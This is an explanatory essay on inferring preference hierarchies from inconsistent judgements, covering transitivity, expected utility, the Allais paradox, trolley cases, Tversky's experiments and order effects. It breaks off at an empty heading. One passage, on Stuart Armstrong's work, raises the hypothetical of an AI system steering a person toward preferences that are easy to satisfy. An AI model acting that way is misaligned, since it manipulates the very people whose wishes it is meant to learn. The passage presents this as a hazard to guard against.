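# Inferring consistent preference hierarchies from inconsistent judgements

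## Judgements, preferences and what consistency requires

Inferring a preference hierarchy means working out how a person ranks options, values or principles from their verdicts on particular cases. Decision theorists, economists and moral philosophers all do this in some form. It is straightforward when the verdicts are consistent, but often they are not. If someone calls one outcome better than a second, the second better than a third, and the third better than the first, no ranking from best to worst fits all three verdicts. Such verdicts can still reveal a good deal about what the person cares about. The problem is how to infer from them the order of priorities they seem to reflect, if they do reflect one.

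niplav, who writes under that name on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives a plain reason for taking the problem up: whatever the ideal of rational preference turns out to be, real people will probably fall short of it, so it is natural to ask how one gets from the real case to the ideal. In a shorter summary, niplav (2023) adds that agents do not start out fully formed. They develop, and may revise their preferences on the way. niplav's search of the academic literature turned up work on pieces of the problem, such as preferences that reverse as a reward draws nearer, but no general treatment.

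### Judgement, choice and preference

A judgement is a person's stated verdict on a case, such as "this outcome is better than that one". A preference is a person's comparative evaluation of two options, which differs from the impersonal claim that one is better than the other, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) explains. A choice is an action. People infer preferences from both judgements and choices, and either can mislead.

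Choices can mislead us about preferences because they also depend on beliefs. A student who picks one degree course over another is guessing where each will lead, so we can infer what she wants from her choice only if we also know what she expected. Some preferences cannot be revealed directly by any choice. For example, a person can prefer one lottery prize to another without being able to choose which to win. The obvious way to learn about such preferences is to ask. The answer can be treated either as another piece of behaviour, like reaching for a particular sweet, or as a report by someone with privileged access to their own mind.

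In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference in terms of choice, without reference to mental states, and some economists still hold that preferences are only patterns in what people choose. Most philosophers and decision theorists disagree, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), and treat a preference as a mental evaluation that helps to explain a choice. The difference matters for contradictory judgements because, if preferences are evaluations behind what people say and do, a judgement can express a preference badly.

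"Hierarchy" also has two senses. It can mean an order of priority, such as one job above another or honesty above politeness, and this is what "preference hierarchy" normally means. It can also mean a set of levels, with preferences about things at the bottom and preferences about those preferences, called meta-preferences, above them. A smoker who would prefer not to prefer smoking has a meta-preference. Preferences about how to settle conflicts between preferences are also meta-preferences.

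### Ana's three jobs

Ana is comparing three job offers. Job P is the most interesting and pays 30,000 a year. Job Q is less interesting and pays 33,000. Job R is the least interesting and pays 36,000. She judges the offers two at a time and attaches to each judgement a strength, a number for how strongly she prefers one option to the other:

- P over Q, with strength 2
- Q over R, with strength 2
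- R over P, with strength 1

Her judgements form a cycle, a chain of preferences that returns to its start. She may think that an extra 3,000 is not worth taking a duller job but that an extra 6,000 is. She ranks the jobs P, Q, R by interest and R, Q, P by pay. Each ranking is consistent on its own, and the cycle arises when she combines them.

The encyclopedia's article on preferences describes a case with the same structure, which the philosopher George Schumm published in 1987. An agent compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each containing a red, a green and a blue ball. The agent prefers the first box to the second because the first has a more attractive red ball and the other colours are equally good. The agent likewise prefers the second to the third for its green ball, and the third to the first for its blue one. In both cases, a different consideration can decide each comparison.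 More generally, Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause showed in 1986 that no rule for combining separate rankings of this kind into an overall one can satisfy four plausible-looking conditions and also guarantee a complete and transitive result.

### Completeness and transitivity

Write A ≽ B for "the person considers A at least as good as B". The other two relations follow from this one. Strict preference, A ≻ B, holds when A ≽ B and not B ≽ A. Indifference, A ∼ B, holds when A ≽ B and B ≽ A. Consistency then means satisfying a stated set of conditions on ≽, and nearly every version of it includes transitivity and often completeness:

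- **Completeness:** for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. The person can compare every pair of options.
- **Transitivity:** for any A, B and C, if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Comparisons carry over along a chain.

Ana satisfies completeness, since she has a verdict on each pair, but she violates transitivity. P ≻ Q and Q ≻ R imply P ≽ Q and Q ≽ R, so transitivity requires P ≽ R. However, she also holds R ≻ P, which rules out P ≽ R by the definition of strict preference.

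Numbers make the failure easy to see. An ordinal utility function assigns a number u to each option so that better options get higher numbers and equally good options get the same one. For a finite set of options such a function exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive. Ana's judgements would need u(P) > u(Q) > u(R) > u(P), and no number is greater than itself. The strengths play no part in this: the cycle would be there whatever numbers she had attached to her three verdicts. (If she would also pay a little for every swap she prefers, she could pay her way round the cycle and end up with the job she started with, which is the idea behind the "money pump" argument for transitivity.)

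Transitivity also applies to indifference, where it is more demanding than it looks. Suppose there are a thousand cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each later one with one more grain than the cup before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a person might be indifferent between each cup and the next. Transitivity then requires them to be indifferent between the first cup and the thousandth, which has 999 grains, but most people would not be indifferent between those two.

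### Incomparability and indifference

Someone who declines to rank two options, A and B, may be indifferent between them or may find them incomparable. An indifferent person has compared the options and finds them equally good, so both A ≽ B and B ≽ A hold. For a person who finds them incomparable, neither holds. Only incomparability violates completeness. niplav draws preferences as a diagram with a point for each option and an arrow for each preference. Two indifferent options are joined by arrows in both directions, while two incomparable options have no arrow between them.

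A small change to one of the options helps to distinguish indifference from incomparability. Suppose Ana hears of a fourth job, S, in another country, and says that she can't put it above or below P. Let P⁺ be the same job as P with 500 more in pay, which she prefers to P. If she was indifferent between P and S, transitivity requires P⁺ ≻ S, because P⁺ ≻ P and P ∼ S. If she found P and S incomparable, this doesn't follow, and she may well say that she can't rank P⁺ and S either.

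Some gaps of this kind close with a little thought, because the person already had a preference and needed more information or time to find it. Other gaps could close in several ways, with nothing determining in advance which, and some may never close. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who can't say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda.

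Choices are a poor guide to incomparability. Someone who has to take one of two jobs will take one, and an observer who identifies preference with choice will record a preference, so completeness holds automatically. If preferences are evaluations, it is much less obvious that a rational person must have one for every pair of options, and many philosophers deny it. Most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey and require only that the person could fill in the missing comparisons without violating any of the other conditions.

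Even with three options, few of the possible patterns of judgement are consistent. Each pair can have an arrow one way, an arrow the other way, both arrows, or none, so the three pairs allow 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 patterns. Only 13 of these are complete and transitive, and only 6 of those are rankings without ties.

### Continuity, independence and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

So far the options have been things a person gets for certain, and for those completeness and transitivity are the only conditions that matter. The standard theory of rational preference also covers lotteries, options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. Write pA + (1−p)C for a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. A and C may themselves be lotteries. The theory then adds two conditions:

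- **Continuity:** if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, there is some probability p for which pA + (1−p)C ∼ B. Some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the option in the middle.
- **Independence:** for any A, B and C, and any p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C. Mixing both options with the same third thing, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking as it was.

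Continuity implies that for any outcome, however bad, some chance of it is small enough to be worth taking for a modest gain. Many people think death is an exception, and would refuse any gamble that risked their life for ten dollars. But they would also cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill they had dropped, which carries a very small risk of death.

To illustrate independence, suppose Ana can choose between two coin tosses. Heads gives her job P in the first and job Q in the second, and tails gives her job R in both. She prefers P to Q, so independence requires her to prefer the first toss. The outcome on tails should make no difference because it is the same in both.

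The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved the theorem that ties the conditions together, in an appendix to the 1947 edition of their *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. The now-standard list of conditions is partly the work of others. As Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, points out, the 1947 appendix did not have independence as a separate condition, and it emerged only gradually in the years that followed. In its modern form the theorem is that a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function u on the outcomes such that, for any lotteries L and M,

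L ≽ M if and only if EU(L) ≥ EU(M).

EU(L) is the expected utility of L, calculated by multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability and adding up the results. The theorem also assumes that the person treats a compound lottery, which has other lotteries as prizes, as equivalent to the simple lottery with the same final outcomes and probabilities. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calls this principle Reduction and lists it as a fifth condition.

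If a person's preferences satisfy the conditions, the function u not only ranks the options but also measures how far apart they are. Suppose someone ranks a holiday in Cardiff above one in Bangkok, and Bangkok above Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is assigned 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must be 3/4. If they are assigned 1 and 5 instead, Bangkok must be 4. On both scales, the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff. The zero and the unit are matters of convention, as they are for temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. In general, if u represents the preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does.

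The person need not calculate anything or have any figures in mind, since the method derives utilities from preferences. The numbers also don't allow comparisons between people. Two travellers with identical preferences could have identical utilities even if one would be delighted to go to Cardiff and the other considers it merely the least bad option. The theorem does not yet apply to Ana, because her preferences have no utility function, not even an ordinal one. Her strengths of 2, 2 and 1 are therefore further judgements that need their own interpretation, rather than distances on a von Neumann–Morgenstern scale.

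### The Allais choices

The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known conflict with independence in *Le Comportement de l'Homme Rationnel devant le Risque* (*Econometrica*, October 1953). It consists of two choices, with amounts in millions of French francs. At the time, 100 million francs was worth roughly 285,000 dollars.

In the first choice, the options are:

- F₁: 100 for certain
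- G₁: 500 with probability 0.10, 100 with probability 0.89, and 0 with probability 0.01

In the second, they are:

- F₂: 100 with probability 0.11, and 0 with probability 0.89
- G₂: 500 with probability 0.10, and 0 with probability 0.90

Many people prefer F₁ to G₁ and G₂ to F₂, both in what they choose and in what they say. A common explanation is that a 1 per cent risk of ending up with nothing looks too high when 100 million is guaranteed. In the second choice, on this account, neither option guarantees a prize, so a slightly higher risk seems worth taking for the chance of a much bigger one.

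No utility function fits both answers. If F₁ ≻ G₁, then

u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.89 u(100) + 0.01 u(0).

Subtract 0.89 u(100) from both sides:

0.11 u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0).

If G₂ ≻ F₂, then

0.10 u(500) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(100) + 0.89 u(0).

Subtract 0.89 u(0) from both sides:

0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(100).

The two results contradict each other, whatever the utilities of the three sums of money. The opposite pair of answers, G₁ and F₂, leads to a contradiction in the same way. The pairs F₁ with F₂ and G₁ with G₂ are both consistent.

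This shows that the usual answers conflict with expected utility as a whole. To trace the conflict to independence takes a further step, and it helps to imagine a draw from a hundred numbered tickets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a version with smaller prizes in this way, and with Allais's own figures the table looks like this:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
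| F₁ | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| G₁ | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| F₂ | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| G₂ | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Within each choice the last column is the same for both options. Cover it up, and the first choice becomes identical to the second.

Mongin turns this observation into a proof. Let H be a lottery that pays 500 with probability 10/11 and 0 with probability 1/11, which is what G₁ and G₂ offer to someone who already knows that one of the first eleven tickets has come up. The argument then runs as follows:

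1. F₁ amounts to 100 with probability 0.11 and 100 with probability 0.89. G₁ amounts to H with probability 0.11 and 100 with probability 0.89.
2. The two differ only in the part with probability 0.11. By independence, F₁ ≻ G₁ if and only if 100 ≻ H.
3. F₂ amounts to 100 with probability 0.11 and 0 with probability 0.89. G₂ amounts to H with probability 0.11 and 0 with probability 0.89.
4. These too differ only in the part with probability 0.11. By independence, G₂ ≻ F₂ if and only if H ≻ 100.
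5. So anyone who gives the usual answers and accepts independence must strictly prefer 100 to H and also strictly prefer H to 100, which the definition of strict preference rules out.

Steps 1 and 3 depend on the principle about compound lotteries, because they replace a one-stage lottery with a two-stage one. Someone who thought that a two-stage gamble differs from a one-stage gamble could give the usual answers and still accept independence. The argument also requires that people's choices match their preferences. Mongin notes that both Allais and his opponents assumed this.

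Ana's judgements and the Allais answers are therefore inconsistent in different ways. Ana's judgements form a cycle of strict preferences, which violates transitivity whatever her attitude to risk. The Allais answers are two preferences about four separate lotteries, so they form no cycle. A person could hold both within a complete and transitive ranking of all lotteries. The answers lead to a contradiction only if we also assume independence and the compound-lottery principle, so whether someone who gives them needs to revise them depends on whether consistency requires those two conditions.

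## What thought experiments reveal about priorities

Ana's verdicts are fairly easy to explain because her jobs differed only in interest and pay. Moral verdicts are often harder to explain. Many people can say at once that an action would be wrong but struggle to say what makes it wrong. Philosophers use thought experiments to find out. In the method of contrast, they describe two imaginary cases that differ in one factor, ask for a verdict on each, and attribute any difference between the verdicts to that factor. Matching verdicts suggest that the person gives the factor no weight, at least in those cases. If the verdicts differ, the size of the difference roughly measures how much weight the person gives the factor.

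### The trolley cases

The best-known cases of this kind began with the British philosopher Philippa Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), in which she imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track to another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and anyone on the track he takes will die. She compared him with a judge facing rioters who hold five hostages and demand a culprit for a crime. The judge doesn't know who committed it, but he could save the hostages by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Each can exchange five deaths for one. Most people say the driver should steer towards the one man, but most are appalled at the idea of framing an innocent man.

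Someone who gives both verdicts is considering more than the number of deaths. To narrow down what else matters, Foot removed the differences between the cases that she didn't want to test. A judge who frames someone also corrupts justice, so Foot replaced him with a private individual who kills an innocent person and passes him off as the criminal. She still found the idea horrifying. In real life the man on the track might escape, while the judge has to make sure that his victim dies, so Foot treated both deaths as certain.

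Foot then considered two principles that could explain the remaining difference. The first was the doctrine of double effect, which Catholic moralists had long used. It holds that a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect even when it would be wrong to aim at that harm, either for its own sake or as a means. The driver foresees a death but does not aim at it, whereas the judge would use a death as a means to save others. The second principle, which Foot came to prefer, is that the duty not to injure people is generally stronger than the duty to help them. The driver will injure someone whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as possible, but the judge would be injuring one man to help five others.

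Both principles fit both verdicts, so deciding between them takes a case on which they disagree. Judith Jarvis Thomson, the American philosopher who named the trolley problem, supplied one in *The Trolley Problem* (1985), replacing the driver with a bystander standing by a switch. If the bystander does nothing, he fails to save the five but doesn't kill them. If he turns the trolley, he kills one man to save them. On Foot's principle he should leave the switch alone, but on the doctrine of double effect he may turn the trolley, because the one death is still a side effect. Most people think he may turn it.

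Thomson also described a version that poses a problem for double effect. The side track now loops back towards the five, and the trolley will stop before it reaches them only because it hits the man on the loop, so hitting him is the means of saving them. Anyone who thinks the bystander may still turn the trolley can't be relying on double effect alone.

The table compares the principles with the usual verdicts. It adds a case in which someone stops the trolley by pushing a heavy man in front of it.

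| Killing one to save five | Counting deaths only | Double effect | Not injuring before helping | Usual verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver steers | may | may | may | may |
| Judge frames a man | may | may not | may not | may not |
| Bystander turns the trolley | may | may | may not | may |
| Someone pushes a man | may | may not | may not | may not |
| Bystander uses the loop | may | may not | may not | disputed |

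Judgements about cases rule out principles more firmly than they support them. A person might let a bystander divert a trolley from five people onto one, but condemn a judge for framing an innocent person to prevent a deadly riot. The same person might also condemn pushing someone off a footbridge to stop the trolley, or diverting it onto a loop where it stops only because it hits someone. These are exactly the answers that follow from the doctrine of double effect, which can permit harm as a side effect but not as a means to a good end. They don't prove that the person accepts the doctrine, since some untested principle could fit the same answers.

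Ratings can also show how much a factor matters. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman asked academics to rate actions from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Pushing the man averaged 5.3, and turning the trolley with a switch averaged 3.7. These actions differ in at least two ways: pushing uses the man as a means, and it involves touching him. In a third scenario, someone uses the man as a means without touching him, by pulling a lever that drops him through a trapdoor into the trolley's path. This averaged 4.5, so about half of the 1.6-point gap seems to come from physical contact and half from the difference between a means and a side effect.

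That division is only approximate. In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, Schwitzgebel (2012) replied to comments on a blog post about an earlier study, saying that he had tried to isolate double effect completely and found it close to impossible. Physical distance, gruesomeness and the order in which people die may all influence a verdict, whether or not anyone would defend them as moral principles. The figures are also group averages, so any individual may weigh the two factors unequally.

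### Inferring a rule from several verdicts

Ana's three verdicts all follow from one rule: take the more interesting job, unless the other pays over 5,000 more. She chooses by interest in the two comparisons where pay differs by 3,000, and by pay in the one where it differs by 6,000. Ana could follow this rule without ever putting it into words or noticing it.

Ana's answers fit any threshold from 3,000 up to just under 6,000, and asking her about two jobs whose pay differs by 4,500 would narrow the range. The rule can also be tested on new cases. Suppose a fourth job, T, is duller than R and pays 39,000. If the rule is right, Ana will prefer R to T, since the pay gap is only 3,000, but she will prefer T to both Q and P.

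A quite different rule also gives her three verdicts. Suppose that each step down in interest, from P to Q or from Q to R, costs a job 4.5 points. A pay advantage of 3,000 earns it 2.5 points and one of 6,000 earns it 10, so that doubling the pay gap quadruples its importance. The comparisons then come out as follows:

- P beats Q by 4.5 − 2.5 = 2
- Q beats R by 4.5 − 2.5 = 2
- R beats P by 10 − 9 = 1

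These are exactly the strengths Ana gave. Under the threshold rule, she ignores pay when the pay gap is small and ignores interest when it is large. Under this second rule, she always weighs both, and her preferences still form a cycle.

The psychologist Amos Tversky worked out when weighing of this sort leads to cycles. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, described a person who compares two options one dimension at a time, converts each difference into an advantage or disadvantage, and adds up the results. In symbols, the person prefers x to y if and only if

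φ₁(u₁(x) − u₁(y)) + … + φₙ(uₙ(x) − uₙ(y)) > 0.

Here uᵢ(x) is the value of x on dimension i, and φᵢ is an increasing function that determines how much a difference on that dimension counts. Tversky proved that with three or more dimensions, the resulting preferences are guaranteed to be transitive only if every φᵢ is linear, so that doubling a difference always doubles its importance. With two dimensions, it is enough for φ₁ and φ₂ to be the same function apart from a change of unit. Ana's second rule fails even this weaker condition, because it counts differences in interest proportionally but squares differences in pay. Someone who scores each option separately and compares the total scores can't have cyclic preferences.

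### Tversky's experiments

Tversky also wanted to know whether real people follow threshold rules like Ana's first one. He called such a rule a lexicographic semiorder. "Lexicographic" refers to dictionary order, in which the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. In a semiorder, differences below some threshold count as ties. His example was an employer who hires the more intelligent applicant unless the applicants' IQs differ by less than three points, in which case the employer hires the more experienced one.

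In the first experiment people chose between gambles, each with a single prize and a chance of winning it:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Cards showed each gamble's prize as a number and its chance of winning as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in probability hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to ignore those differences when two gambles were next to each other in the list, and to choose the one with the bigger prize. When the gambles were far apart, he expected the same people to choose the one with the better chance of winning.

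Tversky tried this on 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight whose first answers fitted the pattern. They came back once a week for five weeks and made each choice 20 times, mixed with choices between other gambles so that they would not remember their answers. Tversky counted one gamble as preferred to another if the person chose it more than half the time. By that definition, six of the eight had intransitive preferences, and for five of them the result was statistically significant. One student chose a over b 75 per cent of the time, b over c 85 per cent, c over d 80 per cent and d over e 85 per cent, but chose a over e only 15 per cent of the time.

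Fewer students showed the pattern when Tversky changed the spacing of the gambles. In a new group of 36 students, 13 showed it for the original gambles, 6 when he widened the gaps in probability, and 8 when he narrowed the gaps between prizes.

In the second experiment, participants chose between college applicants. Each applicant had percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill, and Tversky told the participants that ability was the most important but that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. Of 36 undergraduates, 15 showed signs of a threshold rule. Tversky estimated a threshold for each of them and made up new applicants to match. Cycles then appeared in 30.7 per cent of all sets of three applicants. A threshold rule predicted 30.2 per cent, and transitive preferences with some random variation predicted 19.9 per cent.

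None of these 15 had realised that their preferences were intransitive, and a few firmly denied it. When one of them saw the record, he thought he must have made a mistake. But when Tversky explained the threshold rule to him, he called it reasonable and said he had probably made some decisions that way.

The experiments show that some people follow such rules, but not how many, because Tversky chose both the options and the participants to elicit the pattern. His statistics are also disputed. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) write in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* that the result remained controversial because his analysis didn't allow for participants having different true preference orders. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reanalyzed his data and concluded that unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences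 was still lacking, so some of the cycles may be noise.

### Absolute priority or a heavier weight

People often say that one value comes before another, such as honesty before money or safety before convenience. They may mean that no amount of the second can make up for any loss of the first, or only that a large amount is needed. Let h(A) be how well option A does on the higher value and l(A) how well it does on the lower one.

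- **Absolute priority:** A ≻ B if and only if h(A) > h(B), or h(A) = h(B) and l(A) > l(B).
- **Heavier weight:** A ≻ B if and only if w·h(A) + l(A) > w·h(B) + l(B), for some large number w.

With a limited set of options, it can be impossible to tell whether someone gives one value absolute priority over another or just a much larger weight. Let h and l be an option's scores on the higher and lower values, and let w be the weight on h relative to l. If d is the smallest nonzero difference in h between any two options, and D is the largest difference in l, any w greater than D/d produces the same ranking as absolute priority. A woman who refuses to tell a certain lie for a payment of 100 or 10,000 may rank honesty absolutely above money, or she may instead value not telling this lie at more than 10,000.

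To test whether someone ranks one value absolutely above another, a questioner can offer more of the lower value, such as a million dollars for the same lie. The questioner can also shrink the loss of the higher value, for example by asking about a lie that would never mislead anyone, or replace a certain loss with a small chance of one. Someone who ranked honesty absolutely above money, and applied that ranking to risks, would turn down any sum that came with even a tiny extra chance of lying. This would violate continuity, as does refusing every risk of death, however small, for ten dollars.

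If people judge it acceptable to break one duty to fulfil another in even a single case, the first duty does not have absolute priority over the second. Any number of refusals would still not prove absolute priority, because people might accept a case where more is at stake. Foot observed that nobody may commit murder to bring food to their starving children, even though a parent's duty to provide is as strict as any duty to help. This shows that the duty not to kill is much stronger, but not that it has absolute priority, because people might judge differently if a murder could feed a city.

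The same approach distinguishes Ana's two possible rules. Under the threshold rule, pay has absolute priority when the pay gap exceeds 5,000, and interest has absolute priority below that. If two jobs differ by 3,000 in pay and by only a fifth of the step from P to Q in interest, the threshold rule still favours the more interesting one. Under the weighing rule, the difference in interest is worth 0.9 points and the difference in pay 2.5, so Ana should take the better-paid job. If the jobs instead differ by 6,000 in pay and three full steps in interest, the threshold rule favours the better-paid one, while the weighing rule favours the more interesting one by 13.5 points to 10.

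Strict priority seems to be rare, at least in choices between gambles. Birnbaum (2010) devised three tests of threshold rules and found that few people's choices fitted any version of these rules. Tversky himself thought a rule that never lets one dimension compensate for another was probably too restrictive in many settings.

### Whether a factor has the same weight everywhere

The philosopher James Rachels used the method of contrast to argue that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. In one of his cases, a man drowns his young cousin. In the other, a man sets out to do the same, finds the cousin already drowning, and stands by and watches. The two men seem equally bad. Rachels inferred that the difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter in these cases, and so can't matter in euthanasia either.

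Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objected that arguments of this form assume each factor adds a fixed amount to the overall verdict, whatever else is true of the case. If factors interact, a difference that doesn't matter in one case may matter a lot in another. In Rachels's pair, for instance, both men are so malicious that killing may be hardly any worse than letting die.

Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, discusses an example of interaction drawn from Kant. It is better for a virtuous person to be happy than unhappy, but better for a vicious person to be unhappy. Suppose someone assigns these values:

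| | Happy | Unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 10 | 2 |
| Vicious | −6 | −2 |

Happiness adds 8 in the first row and subtracts 4 in the second. Comparing two virtuous people would therefore give the wrong answer about both the size and the direction of happiness's effect for vicious people.

Brown thinks Kagan's charge applies only to a careless version of additivity, which adds the values of overlapping parts and so counts something twice. Brown shows that careful addition is compatible with Kant's view if we give separate values to "this person is happy if virtuous" and "this person is happy if vicious", instead of one value to "this person is happy". This saves the principle that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts, but not Rachels's inference. The two conditional parts can have quite different values, so we can't infer the value of one from a test of the other.

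A better reply is to test the factor in more than one setting. The trapdoor comparison suggested that physical contact adds 0.8 to the badness of an action, but in both cases behind that figure the victim's death was a means. To find out whether contact matters as much when the death is a side effect, we would need a fourth case that involves contact and a side-effect death. If contact adds the same amount there, we have some reason to treat its weight as stable; otherwise, we have learned that the person's priorities depend on the setting.

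A positive result is more useful here than a negative one, because a single pair of cases can show that a factor sometimes matters but not that it never does. Foot described merchants who sell cooking oil they know to be poisonous, and gravediggers who hand out the same oil to get more work. Only the gravediggers aim at the deaths, but all of them are murderers. As Foot pointed out, this is no objection to double effect, whose defenders claim only that aiming at a harm sometimes makes a difference.

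### Order and wording

The method of contrast also assumes that a verdict depends on the case and not on how or when somebody asks about it. This is often false. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, presented moral scenarios in different orders and found effects of similar size in professional philosophers and in two comparison groups. Their follow-up study, which included the trapdoor case, had 497 participants with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. The average ratings were:

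| | Seen first | Seen second |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing the man | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Dropping the man | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Turning the trolley | 3.2 | 4.2 |

People rate turning the trolley a full point worse after reading about pushing or dropping someone. They condemn the first action and then judge the second one to match. People who see the cases in the other order accept turning the trolley but still condemn the push. This order effect can change what we infer about priorities. When we compare dropping with turning, the difference between harm as a means and harm as a side effect is 1.6 points if we use only the first answers, but 0.1 if we use only the second.

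The wording of a scenario also affected people's choices. In one scenario, a disease threatens 800 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one in four chance of saving them all. The first scenario each participant read was either this one or a similar one about a nuclear accident. When that first scenario described how many people would be saved, 32 per cent of the philosophers and 43 per cent of the non-philosophers chose the gamble. When it described how many would die, 79 per cent of the philosophers and 83 per cent of the non-philosophers did.

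Schwitzgebel and Cushman had expected expertise and reflection to reduce these effects. They told half the participants to consider other versions of each case and made them wait 15 seconds before answering, but this didn't help. Being familiar with the problem or having a stable opinion about it beforehand didn't help either. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26 per cent rated the two trolley cases the same when the case about turning the trolley came first, compared with 56 per cent when it came second. Later studies have confirmed that order affects philosophers' verdicts, according to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021).

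It is less clear whether order also changes people's principles. In the 2012 study, 62 per cent of philosophers endorsed double effect if they had seen the switch case first, and 46 per cent if they had seen the push case first. Schwitzgebel took this to mean that the order had influenced some philosophers' verdicts and that they had then picked a principle to fit. But the follow-up study found no such effect, with figures of 59 and 62 per cent.

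Some apparent framing effects may be reasonable. The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". On that reading, the two sentences describe different options. Schwitzgebel and Cushman replied that the pattern should then have been just as strong in the second scenario each person read, and it wasn't.

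The loop case shows how much people's judgements can depend on the order in which they meet the cases. Most moral philosophers who accept turning the trolley onto the loop had met the simple switch case first. In a passage he quoted under Schwitzgebel's post, the philosopher Mike Otsuka described presenting his students with a man on a bridge and then a version of the loop, before they had heard of the ordinary switch case. Most of those who gave an opinion thought that turning the trolley onto the loop was wrong. In an online survey that counted only people's first answers, opinion on a similar case split evenly.

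One way to deal with order effects is to count only first answers. Another is to ask the same person the questions in different orders on different days, and rely only on the answers that stay the same. Neither method shows which answer is correct when the answers change, but both prevent a questioner from mistaking an effect of how the questions were presented for one of the person's priorities.

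### Partial preferences and short questions

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has tried to limit the influence of the questioner from the start. He wants AI systems to work out what a person prefers and combine the results into a single utility function. He starts with what he calls partial preferences, which are comparisons, within a person's own mental model, of two situations that differ in one respect. Examples include wishing to be rich rather than poor and not wanting to walk down an alley for fear of muggers. Each partial preference has a weight, which is its strength relative to the others.

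This is the method of contrast carried out in a person's own mind. Foot had to construct two cases that differed in only one respect, whereas someone who wishes to be rich already holds everything else fixed. Armstrong acknowledges that treating these mental comparisons as a person's preferences is a choice of definition that the facts don't require.

A person has very few such comparisons in mind at any moment, so most have to be drawn out by asking. Armstrong proposes doing this with "one-step hypotheticals", short questions that a person can answer from a single mental model without entering an unusual state of mind. An example would be "Would you rather have a dull job or a long commute?" Questions that set off a long chain of reasoning don't qualify, because their answers mix several partial preferences and may depend on which came up first.

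His other reason for keeping questions short is that asking can create a preference. Someone who has never thought about a subject may form a view because of how a question directs their attention, and a long exchange can push them to more extreme views than they would have reached alone. The danger is greatest when the questioner has a stake in the answer. An AI system trying to satisfy a person's preferences while still learning them would have a reason to steer the person towards preferences that are easy to satisfy.

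Short questions also have a weakness, because people can be wrong about what they will want. Someone who has eaten apples all week may say today that they want an apple tomorrow, but then prefer an orange when tomorrow comes. Asking repeatedly over a longer period would reveal this mistake, but it would also require more contact between the questioner and the person.

Armstrong also gives less weight to answers about extreme situations, such as what we should do if plants were conscious. Our concepts depend on certain features normally occurring together, and a conscious plant might not be a plant in the sense we are used to. People also misjudge how they would feel in unfamiliar circumstances, for example by expecting a success to satisfy them for longer than it would. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, Armstrong gave the less exotic example of an elected leader who begins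 to act like a dictator. Voters know that they should resist tyranny and accept the results of elections. Armstrong thinks that if they have never considered a case where both principles apply, they don't yet have a preference about it and could decide either way.

On this view, answers about runaway trolleys should count for less than answers about familiar choices. But philosophers use strange cases because ordinary life rarely changes one factor and leaves the rest alone. The conflict is sharpest when a questioner tries to tell whether a person gives one value absolute priority over another or only much more weight. The questioner has to keep raising the stakes, and the higher they go, the less reliable the person's answers are.

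## Whether an inconsistency is an error, a missing detail or a real conflict

Some contradictions survive careful questioning. What to do about them depends on why they arose, and there are three main explanations:

- **Error:** The person has consistent preferences, but at least one answer misreports them. The remedy is to discount the mistaken answer.
- **Missing detail:** Every answer is right, but the questioner has left out something the person cares about. The remedy is to describe the options more fully and leave the answers alone.
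- **Real conflict:** The answers are sincere and the descriptions complete, but the person's priorities still clash. The remedy is to acknowledge the conflict and find some way to settle it.

Any of the three could explain Ana's cycle. She may have misjudged R against P. She may care about something that the labels P, Q and R leave out. Or she may value interest and pay in a way that no ranking of the three jobs can satisfy.

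### Random mistakes

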